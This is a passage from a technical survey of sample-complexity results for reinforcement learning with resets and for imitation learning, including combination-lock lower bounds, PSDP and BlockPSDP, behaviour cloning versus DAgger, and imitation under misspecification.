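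Online learning can be much harder. Jia and colleagues construct a class whose capacity is 2^√H, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, but learning it to accuracy 2^−√H takes 2^Ω(H) episodes. Each episode starts in one of 2²ᴴ combination locks, so an online learner almost never sees the same lock twice. They also show that polynomial bounds hold again if 𝔠 is small and a few core policies account for every path that a policy in Π can take, except for paths through a few states specific to that policy.

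### Images that never repeat

Low coverability in the actual environment does not guarantee that fewer samples are enough, even though 𝔠 describes the worst environment. A combination lock with rich observations is a counterexample. As in the locks of the second section, one wrong action moves the learner from the hidden good states to the bad ones for the rest of the episode, and here only the full secret sequence earns a reward of 1. A learner that could recognize the hidden states could map them in polynomially many episodes, but this learner sees only images, and each hidden state has its own enormous set of them.

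If each hidden state has 10¹⁸ images, the probability that an image repeats at a given step across a million episodes is at most one in two million. The learner doesn't know which images belong to which state, so it learns nothing about the secret sequence from a transition between two new images. It can learn only from the reward, which is 0 unless every action was right. Yet coverability is 2, and the class of all 2ᴴ fixed action sequences contains the optimal policy.

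*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) makes this lock hard even with a generative model by giving the good state 2ᴴ images at each step and the bad state 2²ᴴ. A learner that queries a random image hits a good one with probability about 2⁻ᴴ, or one in a billion for H = 30. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a member of the class needs 2^Ω(H) samples to get within 1/8 of the optimum. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for SimGolf, because a realizable value class would be too large here. Theorists had long suspected that policy-based methods can't explore, and this result shows that the problem is the information available, not any particular algorithm.

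### Policy search by dynamic programming

With μ-resets, the learner doesn't have to find the good states itself. Kakade and Langford introduced this form of access in 2002, and in 2003 Bagnell and colleagues proposed policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP), on which many later methods build. PSDP works backwards from the last step. At step h it does the following:

1. It starts an episode in a state drawn from μ at step h and plays a random action.
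2. It follows the policy it has already learned for the later steps and records the total reward.
3. After n such episodes, it picks the policy in Π whose choices at step h have the highest estimated reward, using the episodes in which the random action agrees with the policy.

Each step is thus a one-step problem with actual rewards as targets. Random play increases the number of samples needed by a factor of only A, compared with Aᴴ for importance sampling over a whole episode.

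The standard guarantee requires policy completeness: for every policy π in Π and every step, some member of Π plays the action with the highest Q^π in every state of that step. PSDP's choice at each step is then close to the best possible one, given what it has learned for the later steps. Its average loss per step over μ is of order √(A ln(|Π|/δ)/n). On the optimal policy's path this loss can be at most C times as large, where C is the concentrability coefficient, and the losses of the H steps add up. PSDP therefore needs on the order of

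H³ C² A ln(|Π|/δ) / ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. For H = 10, C = 5, two actions, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 84 million.

A learner can still need resets when the policy class is complete. In the lock above, the secret action is best wherever the choice matters, so the class of fixed sequences is complete, but the lock is still hard to learn without resets.

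Realizability is weaker, because it guarantees a suitable member of Π only if the learner plays optimally afterwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show with a two-step example that this can make PSDP fail. In a version of their example, Π contains the four fixed sequences of actions a and b. From the start state s, action a leads to a state G that gives a reward of 1 for a and 0.99 for b, and action b leads to a state that gives no reward. A quarter of the first-step resets are to s, and the rest are to an unreachable state r. From r, action a leads to a state Z that gives a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, and action b leads to a state that gives 0.9. Playing a is optimal everywhere, so Π is realizable. The second-step resets are split evenly between the two states that s leads to, and the concentrability coefficient is 4.

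At the second step, a averages 0.5 over the resets and b averages 0.495, so with a thousand samples PSDP picks b almost half the time. This mistake loses only 0.01 of reward in G. But if PSDP picks b there, then at the first step a earns 0.99 from s and nothing from r, or about 0.25 on average. Action b earns nothing from s and 0.9 from r, or 0.675 on average. PSDP therefore picks b again and earns nothing from s instead of 1. Completeness would require a policy that plays a in s and b in r. More data would fix this case, but the gap of 0.01 can be made arbitrarily small.

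The resets in this example never produce Z. PSDP does work with realizability alone if the resets satisfy pushforward concentrability, which here would require them to cover Z. It also works if the resets come from a mixture of policies in Π and satisfy ordinary concentrability, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that its error can then grow by a factor exponential in H. Their hard environment has only about H² states, so a simple online method that keeps a table of them would solve it. The result therefore shows a limitation of PSDP, and it left open whether a better algorithm could succeed.

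### Resets without realizability

If Π need not contain an optimal policy, no algorithm can succeed in general. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add a third hidden state to the lock, a distractor that no policy can reach from the start. A reset puts the learner in the good state with probability ¼, the distractor with probability ¼ and the bad state with probability ½. In the good state or the distractor, the secret action keeps the learner where it is, and any other action leads to the bad state. At the last step, the secret action gives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the distractor, and the other action gives the reverse. The bad state gives a reward of 1 with probability ½.

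From a reset, the full secret sequence earns 1 with probability ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ½. Every other sequence also earns 1 with probability ½, so the learner gets no information about the secret from resets. Learning a policy within 1/16 of the best in Π takes 2^Ω(H) episodes, even though the concentrability coefficient is at most 6.

This construction depends on Π not being realizable. The best last action is different in the good state and the distractor, but a fixed sequence has the same last action in both. Li's thesis therefore listed as an open problem whether realizability helps a learner with μ-resets.

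### Four hidden states and a poisoned lock

Li (2026) settles the question in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*. If the resets satisfy only ordinary concentrability, a learner can need 2^Ω(H) episodes with a realizable class of 2ᴴ policies, even when the concentrability coefficient is at most 4 for all policies, not just those in Π. Under pushforward concentrability, the dependence on the horizon is exp(Θ(√H)) when the number of actions and the coefficient are constant. Li obtained these results with GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, and help from Charlie Hou and Xuchen You.

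The first result uses a lock with four hidden states at each step, again with images that practically never repeat. Episodes begin in the good state. The table shows where each action leads and the reward for ending in each state.

| Hidden state | Secret action, first half | Other action, first half | Secret action, second half | Other action, second half | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
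| Good | Good | Bad | Good | Good | ½ |
| Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | 0 |
| Verifier | Verifier | Neutral | Verifier | Bad | 1 |
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | ½ |

The secret sequence is optimal in every state, so the class of fixed sequences is realizable. Starting from the initial state, the learner earns ½ if its first H/2 actions all match the secret sequence and nothing otherwise.

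In the first half of the episode (after the first step), the resets produce all four states equally often. In the second half they produce only the good and bad states, where actions no longer matter. So the learner can hope to learn something only from resets in the first half. Its final reward there depends on the hidden state it started from:

| Actions from the reset onward | Good | Bad | Verifier | Neutral |
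|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the first half | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Right in the first half, a mistake in the second | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| All right | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The learner can't see which state it started from, and in each of the first two rows it gets 0 or ½ with equal probability. It therefore can't tell whether its first-half actions were right unless all its second-half actions are right too.

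The possible fall from verifier to bad in the second half, which Li calls a "poison" lock, forces the learner to guess roughly H/2 actions at once, whether it begins at the start or at a reset. For H = 100, that means 50 actions, or about 10¹⁵ possible sequences. Without this fall, the learner could work backwards, first finding the secret action at step H/2, then the one before it, and so on.

Policy completeness fails here for the same reason as in the two-step example. If the learner will make a mistake in the second half, the secret action is still best in the good state, but in the verifier state it is better to move to neutral. The resets also violate pushforward concentrability, because the secret action leads from verifier to verifier at the midpoint, but no reset in the second half produces the verifier state.

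### Learning in blocks

Under pushforward concentrability, Li's algorithm BlockPSDP combines PSDP with importance sampling. It divides the episode into K blocks of L = H/K steps and works backwards through them. For each block, it starts from a reset at the block's first step, plays random actions until the block ends, and then follows the policy it has already learned. It picks the policy in Π with the best estimated reward for the whole block. Keeping the error of this choice below η takes on the order of Aᴸ ln(|Π|/δ)/η² episodes.

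Let eₖ be the average loss of the learned policy compared with the optimal one, starting from the resets of block k. Then

eₖ ≤ η + C eₖ₊₁,

where C is the pushforward coefficient. Because Π contains the optimal policy, the learned choice for the block is at most η worse than the optimal policy's choice with the same continuation. What remains is the loss of the continuation in the states where the optimal policy leaves the block. Each of these states is at most C times as likely as under the resets of the next block, and the loss is never negative in any state, since the comparison is with an optimal policy.

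The total error is therefore at most KηCᴷ⁻¹. To bring it down to ε, the algorithm needs on the order of

K² Aᴸ C²⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ ln(K|Π|/δ) / ε²

episodes per block. Longer blocks increase the cost of random play, Aᴸ, while shorter blocks create more boundaries at which errors can multiply. For H = 100 and A = C = 2, the two exponential factors multiply to these values:

| Block length L | Number of blocks K | Aᴸ C²⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ |
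|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in PSDP) | 100 | 8 × 10⁵⁹ |
| 5 | 20 | 9 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| 20 | 5 | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| 100 (importance sampling) | 1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

With L = K = √H, both exponents are of order √H. Quadrupling the horizon to 400 and using blocks of 20 raises the product from 2²⁸ to 2⁵⁸, roughly doubling the exponent. The full bound is still far from practical. For the 2¹⁰⁰ fixed sequences, with blocks of 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 2 × 10¹⁵ episodes, ignoring constants.

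### Why the square root remains

Li also proves that no algorithm can improve on the order of this exponent. In the hard environments, the same secret sequence of √H actions repeats in each of √H blocks, and the pushforward coefficient is at most 8. One eighth of the resets land in "real" states, where finishing block k correctly earns a reward of 1 with probability 4⁻ᵏ and a mistake earns nothing. Half land in decoy states, where a mistake in block k earns 1 with probability 4⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. Correct actions lead from a decoy to a real state at the start of the next block.

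Finishing the block correctly therefore raises the chance of a reward by 4⁻ᵏ/8 through the real states and lowers it by the same amount, ½ × 4⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, through the decoys. The learner sees a difference only if it also gets the whole next block right. The decoys give no reward in the last block, but the signal there is only 4⁻√H/8, so detecting it takes a number of samples exponential in √H. From the start state, the learner would have to guess all √H secret actions.

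The lower bound is weak at moderate horizons. For H = 100, the secret has only ten actions, and the learner can try all 1,024 sequences from the start. But the lower bound rules out a polynomial bound in general. Realizability still gives an exponential improvement under pushforward concentrability, because the agnostic lower bound of 2^Ω(H) also holds under that condition.

### Resets and a local simulator together

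Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that hybrid resets, which combine μ-resets with a local simulator, can make even the agnostic problem tractable. In the lock with the distractor, a learner with hybrid resets can return to the same last-step image and try each action several times. It can then tell from the rewards whether the image belongs to the good state, the bad state or the distractor. Once it can identify last-step images, it can work backwards through the earlier steps.

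Their algorithm, PLHR (Policy Learning for Hybrid Resets), extends this idea to all block MDPs. It samples a limited number of images from the resets and estimates rewards and transitions between them. These estimates form a policy emulator, a small table-based environment in which every policy in Π has nearly the same value as in the true environment. The emulator doesn't have to reproduce the images or their probabilities, so the learner needs neither a model class nor a value class. The number of samples is polynomial in the pushforward coefficient, the number of hidden states, A, H, 1/ε, ln|Π| and ln(1/δ), and Π need not be realizable.

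## Is it enough that an imitator can represent the expert's policy?

In imitation learning, a policy predicts what the expert will do, so the learner can test it against demonstrations. It is enough for the class Π to contain the expert's policy: the number of demonstrations needed then grows only with ln|Π|, without any assumption about coverage, and need not depend on episode length. If the expert's policy lies outside the class, the usual training methods can do worse as episodes get longer, even with unlimited data.

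### Cloning and querying

In imitation learning, an expert plays n episodes with a policy π*. The learner sees the states and actions but no rewards, and must return a policy π̂ that earns nearly as much reward as π*. Behaviour cloning treats this as supervised learning, with the demonstrated states as examples and the expert's actions as labels, and picks the policy in Π that best predicts the labels.

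The supervised guarantee covers only states that the expert visits. After one mistake, the cloned policy may reach states that appear in no demonstration. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, therefore proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which queries the expert during training. In each round it does the following:

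1. It plays its current policy, sometimes letting the expert choose an action.
2. It asks the expert for the right action in every state it visited.
3. It adds these examples to all earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole set.

### The compounding-error argument

Suppose the cloned policy chooses a wrong action with probability e at each step of the expert's path, and one mistake forfeits all later reward. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the classical argument. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs the rewards of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. If each step pays up to 1, the expected loss is

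sum over t of e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹ (H − t + 1) ≤ min{ H, eH² }.

With e = 0.001, the learner loses 4.9 out of 100 when H = 100 and 18.8 out of 200 when H = 200. If the total reward is at most 1, the bound is eH instead of eH².

DAgger can avoid the extra factor of H. To prove this, Ross and colleagues consider policies that follow the learner for the first t steps and the expert afterwards. Moving the switch one step later matters only if the learner errs at that step, in which case it reduces the expected total reward by at most u, the most that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. A learner that errs with probability e per step on its own path loses at most uHe relative to the expert. With rewards of up to 1 per step, u can be as large as H, but it is a small constant if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps.

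The classical argument takes the error rate e as given. The standard supervised bound on e is of order ln(|Π|/δ)/n, which gives a bound of order H ln(|Π|/δ)/n on the loss when total rewards are between 0 and 1. The bound on e and the step from e to the loss are each tight in some environment, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that the combined bound is not.

For example, say the imitator's policy has an error rate of 0.1% per step and H = 100. If the mistakes cluster, the policy may be wrong throughout one episode in a thousand and perfect in all others. It then loses at most 0.001, but 50 demonstrations fail to reveal the problem 95% of the time. If the mistakes are spread out, almost 10% of episodes may contain one. The policy can then lose almost 0.1, but 50 demonstrations miss every mistake less than 1% of the time. The classical bound combines the difficulty of detecting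 clustered mistakes with the larger loss that scattered mistakes can cause.

### Whole trajectories

A better measure of error is ρ, the probability that an episode contains at least one state where π̂ and π* choose different actions. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert plays the episode, because their paths coincide until they first disagree. So if the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total reward is at most ρ below the expert's.

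If all policies in Π are deterministic, the bound for realizable classification from the first section applies, with each whole episode as one example. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π that fits all n demonstrations loses at most ln(|Π|/δ)/n, and realizability guarantees that such a policy exists.

The argument needs a perfect fit. If training leaves an average error of e per step, the mistakes may be scattered, and the loss can again be of order eH. Maximizing the log-likelihood, the sum of log π(a | x) over the demonstrations, is the usual choice in practice and tolerates an imperfect fit better. If the learner gets within η of the best average log-likelihood per episode, its loss increases only by order η.

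The log-likelihood of a trajectory is this sum plus the log-probabilities of the start state and the transitions, which are the same for every candidate. The learner is therefore doing maximum likelihood over distributions of whole trajectories, even though it doesn't know the dynamics. The guarantee from the section on model classes then applies, with trajectories as samples:

D²(trajectories of π̂, trajectories of π*) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

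If the expert is deterministic, ρ is at most four times this distance, and the learner's loss is at most

8 ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough, whether an episode has ten steps or a thousand. For a thousand steps, the classical bound gives about 168,000, ignoring constants.

### Experts that act at random

Two runs of the same stochastic policy can differ, so ρ is no longer useful. But the Hellinger distance still bounds the difference in expected reward, as it did for models. For total rewards between 0 and 1, the learner's loss is therefore at most

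√( 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n ),

again without H. In the example, this requires about 3,400 demonstrations for ε = 0.1. For ε = 0.01 it requires about 336,000, compared with 14,000 for a deterministic expert.

The slower rate is unavoidable in general. Suppose an episode has one step, and the expert plays action a with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. The learner doesn't know which action earns a reward, so it has to find out which expert it is copying, which takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations.

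*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also proves a sharper bound, of order

√( σ² ln(|Π|/δ) / n ) + ln(n) ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here σ² is the part of the reward's variance that comes from the expert's random choices. It is the expected sum, over the steps of an episode, of the squared difference between Q^π*(x, a) and its average over the expert's actions. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds the variance of the total reward.

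The next table gives the number of demonstrations needed for a loss of ε, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In the last column, ε is on a scale from 0 to H.

| Expert | Total reward at most 1 | Reward of each step at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | ln∣Π∣ / ε | H ln∣Π∣ / ε |
| Stochastic | ln∣Π∣ / ε² | H² ln∣Π∣ / ε² |
| Stochastic, and no single action changes the expected reward by more than a constant | ln∣Π∣ / ε² | H ln∣Π∣ / ε² |

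The factor of H² for stochastic experts arises when one random choice determines the reward of every later step. If no single action matters that much, σ² is only of order H.

The class size can also depend on the horizon. If the policies use the same rule at every step, ln|Π| need not grow with H. If they use a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| is typically H times as large, which multiplies every entry in the table by H.

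### What queries still add

Under these bounds, querying the expert has no general advantage. Suppose that an episode starts in a rare state with probability 1/n and then stays there for all H steps. The class contains two policies that differ only in this state, and every correct action earns a reward of 1. A single mistake lowers the total reward by only 1, so u = 1. But n training episodes miss the rare state with probability about 37%, and the learner then has to guess. Averaged over the two possible experts, its expected reward is at least about 0.18H/n below the expert's. Queries don't help, because the learner can ask only about states it has reached. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves a lower bound of this form for every imitation algorithm, with or without queries, and a corresponding one for stochastic experts.

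Therefore, no interactive method can beat cloning on every realizable class, but some can on particular ones. If each step has its own independent rule and rewards are at most 1 per step, a version of DAgger with the logarithmic loss needs a number of episodes proportional to u ln|Π| instead of H ln|Π|. For H = 100 and u = 1, this is a hundred times fewer episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

Querying the expert can also let the learner avoid copying something complicated. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* describes two-step environments in which the expert draws its first action from a very complex distribution, but a bad first action is easy to correct. Cloning needs on the order of ln|Π| demonstrations to learn that distribution, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a number of episodes that depends only on δ.

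In another example, the expert's action at a state it never visits would reveal which policy it follows. A learner that deliberately goes to that state and asks the expert what to do can identify the policy almost at once. DAgger doesn't look for such states, so here it does no better than behavior cloning. The next section covers experts that report values instead of actions.

### Experiments with matching networks

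In the experiments in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the imitator has the same network architecture as the expert, so the class is realizable by design. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the share of the expert's reward that the imitator lost stayed about the same as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. On *BeamRider* it fell slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

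The loss did grow with H when small transformers learned to close sequences of brackets, and it grew slightly in a driving task. The product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices also grew in both cases, which suggests that longer tasks needed a more complex policy. That is consistent with the theory, but weight norms are only a rough stand-in for the class size.

In robotics, actions are continuous, and a cloned policy rarely matches the expert's exactly. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy that meets a standard bound on supervised error can still have errors that compound like 2ᴴ. For example, if the dynamics double every deviation at each step, an initial error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps. This doesn't contradict the results above, which require the distributions of whole trajectories to be close,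 not just the average actions. Action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, reduces the compounding, as does predicting the expert's action from an earlier state.

The guarantees also assume that the learner acts in the same environment as the expert. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) drops this assumption, but allows the learner to stop an episode when it reaches unfamiliar states.

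### Why coverage and completeness are unnecessary

In the previous section's combination lock, a learner with the class of all 2ᴴ action sequences needed exponentially many episodes to find the secret sequence from rewards. An imitator needs only one demonstration, because the demonstration shows the sequence.

A demonstration tests every policy in the class at every step, whereas an episode in reinforcement learning may give no information about most candidates. The data also come from the policy that the learner wants to match, so the concentrability coefficient for that policy is 1. The learner doesn't need data from elsewhere, because a policy that agrees with the expert throughout an episode never leaves the expert's path. Bellman completeness isn't needed either, because the labels are the expert's actions, not targets built from the learner's own estimates. However, the learner needs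 an expert and, without rewards, can't tell how to improve on it.

### When the expert lies outside the class

Most of this depends on realizability. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens without it. They look for an algorithm with a guarantee of the form

D²(π̂, π*) ≤ C_apx × (smallest D²(π, π*) for π in Π) + a statistical error that vanishes as n grows,

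where D² again compares distributions of whole trajectories. Their main example is a language model. The state is the text so far, an action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss is behaviour cloning.

A version of one of their constructions shows how this can fail. The expert answers every prompt with a string of 100 tokens, all b for a rare kind of prompt (0.1% of the total) and all a for the rest. The class contains two policies:

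- Policy 1 is perfect except on the rare prompts, where it gives each b a probability of only 1/10.
- Policy 2 is perfect except on another 20% of prompts, where its first token is wrong one time in five.

Policy 1 produces a wrong string for 0.1% of prompts and policy 2 for 4%. But the average logarithmic loss is 0.001 × 100 × ln 10 = 0.23 for policy 1 and 0.2 × ln(5/4) = 0.045 for policy 2. With enough data, the learner therefore picks policy 2, which is wrong 40 times as often. With strings of ten tokens, the loss of policy 1 would be only 0.023, and the learner would pick it. The loss of policy 1 grows with H because the logarithmic loss adds a penalty for every token of a string that is wrong anyway.

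Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C_apx for the logarithmic loss is at most of order H ln(W)/δ, where W bounds the ratio of the expert's action probabilities to those of any policy in the class. Without such a bound, C_apx can be infinite. The learner can remove the factor 1/δ by training on several parts of the data and choosing among the resulting policies with a more robust test. If it also has access to the expert's probabilities, as when a small model learns from a large one, it can mix them into its own during training, which replaces ln W with ln(Hn).

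The factor H remains for any method that fits the policy one step at a time, even with unlimited data and, in some cases, with queries to the expert. But in the environment used to prove this, the best policy in the class has an error of 2⁻ᴴ, so H times that error is still negligible. The result rules out a better general guarantee but doesn't show that large errors must occur.

A method that compares whole trajectories can avoid the factor. The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from the statistics literature, scores a policy π against a rival π′ by averaging

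τ = (√(1/q) − 1) / (√(1/q) + 1)

over the demonstrations, where q is the probability of the demonstrated actions under π divided by that under π′. It chooses the policy whose worst score against any rival is lowest. Since τ lies between −1 and 1, no single trajectory can dominate. In the example, the rare prompts contribute 0.001 to the score of policy 1 against policy 2, and the other 20% contribute −0.011, so policy 1 wins. With this estimator C_apx is a constant, but the search over pairs of policies is impractical for large classes.

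### Accuracy and computing time

Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether an efficient algorithm could do as well. They consider the class of models in which the probability of the next token is proportional to exp⟨θ, φ⟩, where φ is a known vector of features of the text and θ is unknown. If this class is realizable, maximizing the likelihood is efficient and accurate.

Without realizability, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can bring C_apx down to exp((ln H)^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0, a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of H. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that it is hard to learn a hidden parity rule from examples with noisy labels. It leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor such as √H.

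More computation can reduce C_apx somewhat. For a vocabulary of two tokens, one algorithm splits the text into blocks of K tokens and applies a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator to each, which reduces C_apx to order H/K. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K but rises steeply with K. With K = H^⅓, C_apx is of order H^⅔ and the running time is exponential in roughly H^⅔. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this means using blocks of ten, which lowers C_apx from about 1,000 to about 100, ignoring constants, in time exponential in about 100.

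Experiments suggest that misspecification matters in practice. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts that see the full state of a simulated walker, dog or humanoid. The imitators see only the last three observations, so they may be unable to reproduce the expert. The paper measures the share of the total reward that an imitator loses, relative to its error in predicting actions. As the horizon rose from 50 to 450 steps, this ratio increased strongly for cloning and less for DAgger. The tasks resemble Walker2d, where imitators with networks matching the expert's showed little dependence on the horizon. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that misspecification is a more fundamental cause of the increase than limited data.

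Their theory shows that even the best policy in the class can get further from the expert as the horizon H grows. Suppose each observation is misleading with probability q. If the dynamics are random enough, earlier observations don't help identify the current state, and in the worst case every available policy's trajectory distribution differs from the expert's by at least order min{1, qH}. With deterministic dynamics, an imitator that uses the whole history can get within order q of the expert's distribution, whatever the horizon.

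### Acting in the environment

A learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to find out which mistakes hurt its performance. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) let the learner act in the environment but not query the expert.

If the learner knows the dynamics, it can compute the occupancy of every policy and choose the one that best matches the demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues do this with a tournament between all pairs of policies. For discounted rewards, the loss is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest distance between the expert's occupancy and that of any policy in Π, plus a statistical error. This bound is linear in the effective horizon, but the tournament is infeasible for neural networks. Jia and colleagues show that if the dynamics are unknown, the learner may need exponentially many interactions, even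 with access to the expert's values.

Their practical algorithm, GUITAR, therefore needs more structure. It has a class 𝓡 of reward functions that contains the true one, and alternates between two steps:

1. It moves towards a reward function that makes the expert look better than the learner's policies so far.
2. It trains a policy for this reward with PSDP, starting episodes from states in the demonstrations or in other data.

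PSDP needs policy completeness, as in the previous section, but the reward now changes from round to round. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore define an error ε_Π that covers every policy in Π and every reward in 𝓡. It is the largest gap between the improvement that the best action in each state would bring and the improvement that the best single policy in Π can bring, averaged over the expert's states. With unlimited demonstrations and rewards of up to 1 per step, the loss after N rounds is at most

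H ε_Π + H² η + H √( ln|𝓡| / N ),

where η is the error of PSDP. More interaction reduces the last two terms but not the first. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the first term as linear in the horizon, which is correct if ε_Π stays constant, but ε_Π can itself be as large as H.

The choice of starting states matters too. A robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to reach that point, so practising from the expert's states can waste time. The analysis supports starting from states that cover the best policy the learner can carry out. In a maze where a simulated four-legged robot could not follow the expert's route, it learned faster from such states than from the expert's. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the more severely misspecified of the task's two versions.

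These starting states came from an optimal policy within the learner's class, which would not normally be available in practice. The theory also leaves out whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes. For example, no policy can recover at the edge of a cliff, and ε_Π does not reflect this.

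## Is it enough that an imitator can represent the expert's values?

Representing the expert's values is enough if the learner can ask the expert for the right action in states the learner itself reaches, but not if it has only demonstrations. A class that contains the expert's value function can be far smaller than one that contains the expert's policy, because experts often choose between equally good actions, and the rule they use to choose doesn't affect the values.

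### Equally good answers

Suppose an episode has one step. The learner sees a question, gives one of two answers, and earns a reward of 1 if the answer is acceptable. Both answers to every question are acceptable, and the expert picks between them by a complicated habit. A single reward function describes this problem, and a learner that knows it earns the full reward without any demonstrations. If there are a thousand questions, a learner that tries to copy the expert has to find the right policy among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic ones. The demonstrations show the expert's answers only to the questions they contain.

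In a one-step problem, the expert's values are the rewards. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes reward realizability, which means that a class 𝓡 of reward functions contains the true one, and allows the expert's policy to be anything. For an optimal expert, this is a weaker assumption than policy realizability. Given a class Π that contains the expert's policy, the learner can turn each policy into an artificial reward function that assigns 1 to every answer the policy might give and 0 to the rest. The resulting class is no larger than Π, and a learner that comes within ε of the expert under the expert's artificial reward also does so under the true reward. But a small reward class does not yield a small policy class that contains the expert.

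Maximum likelihood, the standard method for policy classes, can fail here. Suppose the learner considers two reward functions, where r₁ accepts only the first answer to each question and r₂ accepts both. If r₁ is the true reward, an optimal expert always gives the first answer, which both functions accept. A policy that gives the first answer to every question in the data and the second answer to all others is optimal under r₂ and has the highest possible likelihood, but it is wrong on every new question.

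The problem remains even if the learner is restricted to one policy per reward function, which chooses uniformly at random among the answers that function accepts. Suppose the true function accepts 11 of 20 possible answers and a false one accepts 10. The two sets share one answer, which the expert always gives. The policy for the true function gives this answer with probability 1/11, and the policy for the false one gives it with probability 1/10. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false function's policy, which is right only 10% of the time.

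Joshi and colleagues look instead for answers that are good under many of the surviving reward functions. Their algorithm gives every function a weight of 1 and does the following for each question:

1. It gives the answer that has the largest total weight of functions accepting it.
2. It looks at the expert's answer and drops every function that rejects it.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining function that rejects the algorithm's own answer.

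Step 3 works even though the learner never finds out whether its own answer was right. The functions that gain weight accept the expert's answer and reject the learner's. Step 2 drops the functions that accept only the learner's answer, and their total weight is at least as large, so the total weight of all functions never grows. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true function, which cannot exceed the total, so the learner makes at most log₂|𝓡| mistakes, or 19 for a million reward functions. Without step 3, it can make about |𝓡|/2 mistakes.

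For randomly drawn questions and an optimal expert, this gives a bound on the number of demonstrations of order ln(|𝓡|/δ)/ε. A version with gentler updates needs on the order of ln(|𝓡|/δ)/ε² demonstrations for an arbitrary expert. Neither bound depends on the number of possible answers.

### Why rewards are not enough over two steps

A reward function specifies which states are good but not how to reach them. Suppose an episode starts in one of N states, where one action leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0. The learner knows both rewards, so its reward class has a single member. But the right action can differ between start states, and querying the expert or trying an action in one start state gives the learner no information about the others. With 1,000 equally likely start states, a learner that guesses in the ones it has not seen needs about 1,600 episodes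 to reduce its average loss to 0.1.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove a lower bound of order N/ε episodes for two-step problems with N start states and a single known reward function, even if the learner can query the expert in every state it visits. This rules out a general bound polynomial in log|𝓡|. The expert's value function identifies the right action in each start state, assigning it 1 and the other action 0, so a class of value functions that covers all 2ᴺ possibilities must have 2ᴺ members.

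If the transitions are deterministic and the learner knows them, it can treat a whole sequence of actions as one action. The problem then has a single step, so the method of Joshi and colleagues applies.

### The values of every policy the learner tries

With unknown transitions, a learner can work with values instead of rewards. Let π* be the expert's policy, and write Q(x, π) for the average of Q(x, a) over the actions that π chooses in x. For any policy π,

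J(π*) − J(π) = sum over h of E[ Q^π(xₕ, aₕ) − Q^π(xₕ, π) ],

where the expectation runs over the expert's states and actions. The proof is the switching argument from the analysis of DAgger, except that here the expert plays first and π takes over.

Demonstrations are enough to estimate everything on the right except Q^π. If 𝓠 contains Q^π, the learner's loss is at most the largest value of the sum over all Q in 𝓠. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) turns this into a game between a value function and a policy. Its algorithm, SPOIL (Saddle-Point Offline Imitation Learning), repeatedly picks the function in 𝓠 that makes the expert look best compared with the current policy, then shifts the policy towards actions with high values under that function. SPOIL needs no access to the environment and no assumptions about the expert's policy.

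The guarantee is for discounted rewards. On a scale where the total reward lies between 0 and 1, SPOIL needs on the order of

- d / ((1 − γ)²ε²) state-action pairs from the expert if 𝓠 is linear in d known features,
- log A log|𝓠| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) for a general class,

up to logarithmic factors. In a one-step problem its assumption reduces to reward realizability, but the algorithm of Joshi and colleagues then has a better bound, with 1/ε² and no log A. The difference matters when an action is a whole text, because log A then grows with the length of the text.

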